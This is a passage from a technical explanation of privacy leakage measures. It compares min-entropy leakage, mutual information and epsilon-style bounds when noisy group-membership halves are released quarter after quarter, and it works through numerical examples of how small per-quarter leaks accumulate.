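Min-entropy leakage can miss small gains that later accumulate. In the earlier example, where members fall into one half or the other afresh each quarter, min-entropy leakage is zero for any single quarter, but 0.035 bits for two quarters together and 0.097 bits for three. An auditor who approved each quarter because its leakage was zero would therefore approve a combined record that does leak. Mutual information is 0.053 bits for each quarter, including the first.

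The chain rule also divides the total mutual information exactly among the quarters. Each quarter's share is the amount it adds to the total, which equals the average of what it reveals to observers with each possible history. Increases in min-entropy leakage also add up to its total, because they are differences between successive totals, but they need not equal the corresponding average. In the example, quarter 2 raises total min-entropy leakage by 0.035 bits. Calculated separately for each history, quarter 2 leaks nothing about members who were in half a in quarter 1 and 0.083 bits about those who were in half b. The average is 0.042 bits, so the two calculations give different values for how much quarter 2 added.

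Limits on pointwise leakage and on ε also add up over successive releases, but the total is only a ceiling. After ten quarters of published halves with 40% noise, the odds of an attribute could have changed by a factor of up to 1.5^10, or about 58, which would raise a probability of 28% to 96%. Reaching that ceiling requires ten identical published values and an attribute that completely separates members who are always busy from those who are always quiet. Even a member who was busy in every quarter would appear busy in all ten only 0.6% of the time. The ceiling is the right figure to use when making a promise to every member, while mutual information better describes how much the record usually reveals.
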